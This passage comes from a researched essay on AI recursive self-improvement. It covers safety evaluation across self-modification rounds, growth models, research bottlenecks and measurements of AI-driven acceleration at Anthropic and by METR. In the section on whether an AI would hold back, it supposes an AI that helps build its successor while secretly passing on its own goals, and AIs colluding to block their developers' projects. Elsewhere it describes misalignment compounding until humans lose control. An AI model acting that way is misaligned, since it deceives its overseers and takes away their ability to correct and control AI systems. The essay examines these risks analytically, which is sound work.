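| Qwen3.6-27B | 2 | 80.5% → 17.0% | 83.8% → 86.9% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 2 | 100% → 27.7% | 71.2% → 66.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 | 98.7% → 37.7% | 87.4% → 88.4% |
| Safin-1 | 1 | 64.8% → 43.4% | 72.2% → 73.7% |

The checker guards against slow decline by comparing each new version's helpfulness and ability to follow instructions with those of the original model, not the previous version. Suppose it allows a loss of two points. If it compared each version with the one before, a model could lose ten points over five rounds without failing the check. Comparing it with the original limits the total loss to two points.

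This protects only the abilities that the checker measures. The checker did not measure scientific reasoning, where Ministral lost five points. Each figure comes from a single run, so part of the loss may be chance, but Moser and colleagues' example gives reason to expect this kind of loss.

*ReSI* shows that a model can be changed repeatedly without becoming less safe, at least over a few rounds and when the changes are selected for safety. But a separate model, GPT-4o, directed the research, so the models did not improve themselves, and the procedure was the same in every round. Zheng and colleagues therefore call their method recursive only in a "bounded, operational sense".

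### How little of the evidence tests recursion

Other studies of self-improvement have similar limits. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviewed 114 studies from before mid-October 2026, 90 of which described their own systems as recursive self-improvement. It distinguished evidence that the final system is better from evidence about the process that produced it.

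Of the 90 studies, 60% tested the final system on tasks that were not used to choose which changes to keep. Only 22% ran the whole process at least twice and checked the results independently. With one run, nobody can tell whether the process usually works or happened to work that time.

Chance alone can produce what looks like steady progress. If a process tries 99 changes that have no effect on performance and keeps each one that scores higher than the current version, it will accept about four on average, because scores vary at random. If that variation has a standard deviation of two points, the score will appear to rise by about five points. If any of the accepted changes also weakened safety, the system would be less safe and perform no better.

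New test tasks don't solve the problem if the same biased judge marks the answers. In one study the review cites, a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while their accuracy on hidden tests stayed the same.

The strongest claim a study can make is that a system has become better at making improvements. Suppose any method would add 10 points to system A and 80 to system B. If an early method is applied to A and a later one to B, the later method will look far better, even though the two are equally good. A fair test gives both methods the same starting system and budget. Of the 26 studies that claimed a better method of improvement, 23 made some related comparison, but only four ran this test.

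Even these figures may be too high. An AI assistant did most of the coding for the review, and a person independently coded a random sample of 30 studies. The two disagreed in 177 cases, and a third reader sided with the person in 174 of them. Among the sampled studies that called their systems recursive, 45% rather than 60% had properly separate test tasks, and 14% rather than 22% had repeated, independently checked runs.

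There is even less evidence about safety. Pu and colleagues found that studies of systems that revise their own method of improvement focus more on gains in ability than on whether the systems keep to their constraints. Of the systems described here, Hyperagents comes closest to being recursive, because it can change how it makes improvements. Roesner and Kohno's result for it concerns one security flaw they deliberately provoked, not a gradual loss of safety. The Darwin Gödel Machine has no safety scores, and the other experiments that measured safety kept the procedure for making changes fixed. None of these experiments tracked a broad measure of safety over many generations of a system that was also changing how it improves.

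### Compounding faults or better remedies

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes two possible outcomes if AI systems begin to build their own successors. In one, today's models pass their rare misaligned behaviour on to their successors, and it becomes more frequent and less understood with each generation until people lose control.

The other possibility is that the models are well enough aligned, and good enough at research, to find solutions that people have not. If they can't find any, they might be wise enough to stop development themselves. Work by Anthropic's automated researchers gives some support to this possibility, but only for failures that people had already defined.

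The two paths could look alike for some time, since on both the models would keep getting more capable and would report progress on alignment. Anthropic says people may not be able to build and check the tools needed to tell which path they are on.

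## How fast self-improvement can go and what might limit it

Overseers need time to build and use such tools. Suppose a safety assessment takes three months. If developers produce one new version a year, overseers can finish long before the next one arrives. If developers produce one a week, about 13 newer versions will exist by the time overseers finish assessing the first. More staff could assess several versions at once, but faults that appear only after months of use would still take months to find.

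Fast progress can also mean bigger jumps between versions. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) warns that bigger jumps would remove society's chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. Defences may also speed up less than threats. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and administer every dose of a vaccine.

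### A simple model of growth

Researchers often model self-improvement with an equation that links the speed of improvement to the capability AI has already reached:

d*I*/d*t* = *kI*<sup>*r*</sup>

Here *I* is capability, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. The exponent *r* measures how strongly capability feeds back into progress. It is 1 if doubling capability doubles the speed of improvement, below 1 if the speed less than doubles, and above 1 if it more than doubles.

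The table shows how long each doubling of capability takes if capability is 1 today and initially improves at a rate of 1 a year. If that rate never changed, the first doubling would take a year.

| *r* | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 10 months | 3.3 years | 19 years | 62 years |
| 1 | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months | 6.9 years |
| 3/2 | 7 months | 8 weeks | 9 days | 1.9 years |

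The first doubling takes about the same time in all three cases, so an overseer could have trouble telling early on which one applies. For the tenth, the overseer has 19 years to check the doubling in one case and 9 days in another, which is less than the 14 days Anthropic now waits before using a new frontier model to improve future AI.

For *r* = 3/2, the equation gives infinite capability after exactly two years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this. Some limit would prevent it, although the equation might describe a very large rise before that limit applied. He also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity, for example if the speed of improvement is proportional to *I* log *I*.

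Ord thinks researchers have neglected the "generation time", which is the time it takes to get from one AI to the next. Capability can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. According to Chan and colleagues, a training run can now take three months or more. If runs kept taking that long, an overseer would face at most four generations a year. But if each generation were ten times as capable as the last, the fourth would be 10,000 times as capable as the system at the start of the year. Developers can also avoid the wait by improving one model repeatedly after its main training.

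### Whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration

Ord derives *r* from a standard economic model of research, in which capability means how much work an AI gets out of a given amount of computing power. In the model, λ measures how much it helps to have more researchers at the same time, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research and the supply of computing power is fixed, then *r* = 1 + λ − β. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.4, for instance, *r* is 1.3 and growth accelerates. If β is 0.9 instead, *r* is 0.8.

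The best recent estimates come from Ho and Whitfill, whose work Chan and colleagues report. They used historical data to estimate the "returns to research effort" in three subfields of AI, and their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. These returns differ from the exponent in the table, so they can't be used directly in the equation, but progress again accelerates when the value is above 1. If AI did all the research, the returns stayed this high and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half. Chan and colleagues stress that the data are limited and the uncertainty is large.

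AI does not yet do all the research. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), for acceleration to sustain itself, the product of three quantities must exceed 1: how much extra research effort raises AI's efficiency, how much that efficiency raises its capabilities, and how much more research effort those capabilities provide. If the product were 0.5, a 10% gain would lead to another 5%, then 2.5%, and the total would approach 20%. To pass the threshold, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, would have to provide about 15% more research effort. A rough calculation from the last two years of progress puts the real figure below that. Chan and colleagues agree that AI has not reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably getting close.

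A system could also pass the threshold and later fall back below it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the boost that AI gives to research with the rate at which research gets harder. Progress speeds itself up while the ratio of the first to the second is above 1. Suppose one approach to AI can never take capability past 10, and the ratio is (10 − capability)/4. The ratio is 2 when capability is 2, 1 when capability is 6, and 0.5 when capability is 8. Acceleration would therefore end well before capability reached 10, unless somebody found a new approach with a higher limit.

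### The case against sustained acceleration

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that nobody has justified the growth rates needed for an intelligence explosion, in which self-improving AI quickly becomes orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Ordinary growth is too slow. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years, and even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

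Thorstad argues that such a claim needs very strong evidence, and that a period of fast growth is not enough because fast growth often ends. World population grew so quickly for much of the twentieth century that a 1960 model predicted it would be infinite by 2026. Forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise predicts that friction will bend such curves into an S shape long before they reach infinity.

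He also argues that good ideas get harder to find because researchers find the easy ones first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced fewer than one. Computer chips improved at a steady rate from 1971 to 2014, but only because research spending grew enough to offset an eighteenfold fall in research productivity.

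The growth model allows for this through β. The chip industry had to find and pay for its extra researchers, but in automated AI research each advance makes more AI labour available. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, a single developer's computers could do the work of at least millions of top researchers, whereas the leading companies now employ thousands. We therefore can't tell from the history of drugs and chips whether AI research would speed up or slow down.

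Thorstad's point about evidence is harder to answer. Ho and Whitfill's estimates describe past research, done mostly by people, and an intelligence explosion would require returns to stay high while AI improved by several orders of magnitude. But an overseer could fall behind long before that, because a tenfold increase in pace would make a three-month assessment far too slow even if the increase lasted only a year.

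### Limits from data and computing power

According to another argument, an agent can't become superintelligent just by rewriting itself. To achieve its goals, it has to predict its surroundings, and even a perfect reasoner can't make better predictions than its data and computing power allow. For example, an agent that estimates how often a bent coin lands heads from 100 tosses will typically be off by about five percentage points. A badly written agent could do worse, and could improve by fixing its code, but no rewrite would reliably get the error down to 2.5 points, which takes about 400 tosses.

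The limit applies only while the data and computing power stay the same. An agent could get more data by running experiments and more computing power by buying computers, which is a reason for overseers to control its access to both. Mathematics needs no new observations, and the AI-written proofs of 2026 came from reasoning about existing definitions.

Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028, internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of AI progress. In mathematics and programming, however, models can train on their own attempts once these have been checked. AI agents can also test changes to AI systems quickly, while progress in biology may have to wait for slower and more expensive experiments.

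Computing power for those tests could be the tighter limit. According to Chan and colleagues, the little data available suggest that better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Researchers don't yet know whether experiments have to grow that much. Small experiments use little computing power, but they may not show what will work in a large model.

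### When one part of the work can't speed up

Speeding up part of a process makes the rest take up a larger share of the total time. According to Amdahl's law in computing, if a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast, the whole process becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast.

Suppose a research project takes ten days, with eight spent on coding and experiments and two on decisions that only people can make. If AI does the coding and experiments ten times as fast, the project takes 0.8 + 2 = 2.8 days, which is about 3.6 times as fast. If AI does them a hundred times as fast, the project is 4.8 times as fast. As long as people still need two days, the project can't be more than five times as fast. If AI also learned to make half of those decisions, that limit would rise to ten times.

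Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied similar reasoning to Anthropic's report that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as before. He assumed that researchers spent half their time coding before AI and that AI didn't help with the other half. If extra code were useless without an equally large increase in other work, researchers would have had no reason to more than double their code output. The eightfold rise is therefore evidence against such a strict bottleneck.

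Kwa then used a standard formula in which each extra line of code helps less than the one before. Under this formula, eight times as much code makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. Research also needs computing power, so the overall pace rises less, to about 1.8 times what it was. If AI uses nearly twice as many lines to do the same job, the researcher becomes only about twice as productive. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

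### Whether an AI would hold back

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib argues that even an AI able to improve itself might choose not to. A more capable system with different goals could threaten whoever built it, which gives the AI the same reason to be careful that people have.

Salib's example is an AI that gets credit only for the paper clips it makes itself. If it builds a more capable AI with the same rule, the new AI gets credit only for its own paper clips, so the two compete for steel and the newer one wins. The first AI could try to avoid this by giving both credit for a shared total. Salib thinks this would still leave most of the problem unsolved, and that an AI that rewrites its own code faces much the same difficulty as one that builds a separate successor.

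Whether an AI refrains from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: to improve itself, to recognise the danger of doing so, and to align a more capable system with its own goals. An AI that could improve itself before it could recognise the danger would do so. Salib thinks AI will probably recognise the danger before it can solve alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time once AI is roughly as capable as people, at least if the AIs get to decide.

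This argument fits an agent that has lasting goals and chooses its own projects, but it fits less well with systems that developers train to do AI research. A model that refused to help build its successor would fail at its task, and training would tend to remove the refusal. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for a more capable model when researchers asked it to. A language model can also explain the danger without acting on it, so the argument applies only if the model also cares about goals that a successor might abandon.

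Even an AI that did care might not refuse to help build its successor. If people or other AIs would build the successor anyway, by refusing it would only lose its influence over the result. It might do better to take part and secretly pass on its own goals, which would be much worse for the overseer than an open refusal. Salib expects AIs to be better than people at cooperating to avoid an arms race. But AIs that could jointly block a project their developers wanted would already be partly out of control.

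The pause he predicted has not happened so far. This doesn't refute him, because current models are still worse than people at choosing what to research.

### What Anthropic has measured

The most detailed public figures on AI's share of AI research come from Anthropic. Chan and colleagues report the company's estimate that AI completed 26% of its research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Anthropic has also published measurements of code, experiments and research judgement, and the results are less impressive where the work is less clearly defined.

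- Code: in the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity. On the most open-ended programming tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May, up 50 percentage points in six months, but another copy of Claude judged the results.
- Experiments: Anthropic asks each new model to make a small training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting program was, so real training runs would not speed up as much.
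- Research judgement: Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked models what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the work had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

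Staff impressions are less reliable. In a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had judged an earlier staff survey to be weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. In a 2025 METR experiment that Kwa describes, programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

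Experiments can also underestimate how much AI helps. In a later study by METR (2026), 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks from the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. The study therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helps most, so its estimate of the benefit was probably too low.

### METR's estimate of the pace

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks from August to October examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that, on well-specified tasks, the company's models are probably improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were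 1.3 or 3 times.

The estimate is based partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

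*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't fully check this conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks.

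METR tentatively guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training is not the cause. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company with more productive researchers would also give them more computing power for experiments. In the model he uses, progress is proportional to labour<sup>0.55</sup> × computing power<sup>0.45</sup>. If AI quadruples the labour, progress becomes about 2.1 times as fast, or four times as fast if the company also quadruples the computing power for experiments. Allowing for this, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. If he is right, limits on computing power for research would slow self-improvement considerably.

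The same kind of model implies that researchers have sped up far more than progress has. Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI would have to make researchers' labour 4 to 9 times as productive to double the overall pace of progress. Because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, she thinks the required multiple may now be about 10. That is well above Kwa's estimate from July, and she considers it very uncertain.

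METR's result is strong evidence against the view that bottlenecks already cancel out whatever AI contributes to AI research, but it does not show that acceleration will sustain itself. One observed doubling is consistent with at least two outcomes. The pace could double once as AI takes over the easier work, then rise by 10% and then by 1%, soon levelling off. Or it could double again in six months and again in three, and the overseer would face something like the last row of the growth table. As Liu and colleagues point out, a large gain in one generation need not shorten the next, and the increasing work needed to validate changes may slow the process down.

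The estimate also doesn't show whether AI is getting better at judging safety, because it covers only tasks with clear answers. The models could become more capable at twice the old rate without becoming more useful for safety assessments as quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models are also getting harder to measure.

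### Human review as the bottleneck

Anthropic has already hit one of the bottlenecks that Amdahl's law predicts. Its engineers and models produce so much code that human review now holds up the work. If code output grew eightfold while reviewers' total hours stayed the same, each line would get an eighth as much review time.

An automated Claude reviewer now also reads proposed changes. Anthropic tested it on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, so it is useful alongside human review but would be a poor replacement for it.

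The incentive to replace people grows as everything else speeds up. In the ten-day project, people's decisions take up 20% of the time at first. Once AI does its part a hundred times as fast, they take up 96%, so the company can save almost no more time unless it cuts those decisions. Some of them may be checks on whether the next version is safe.
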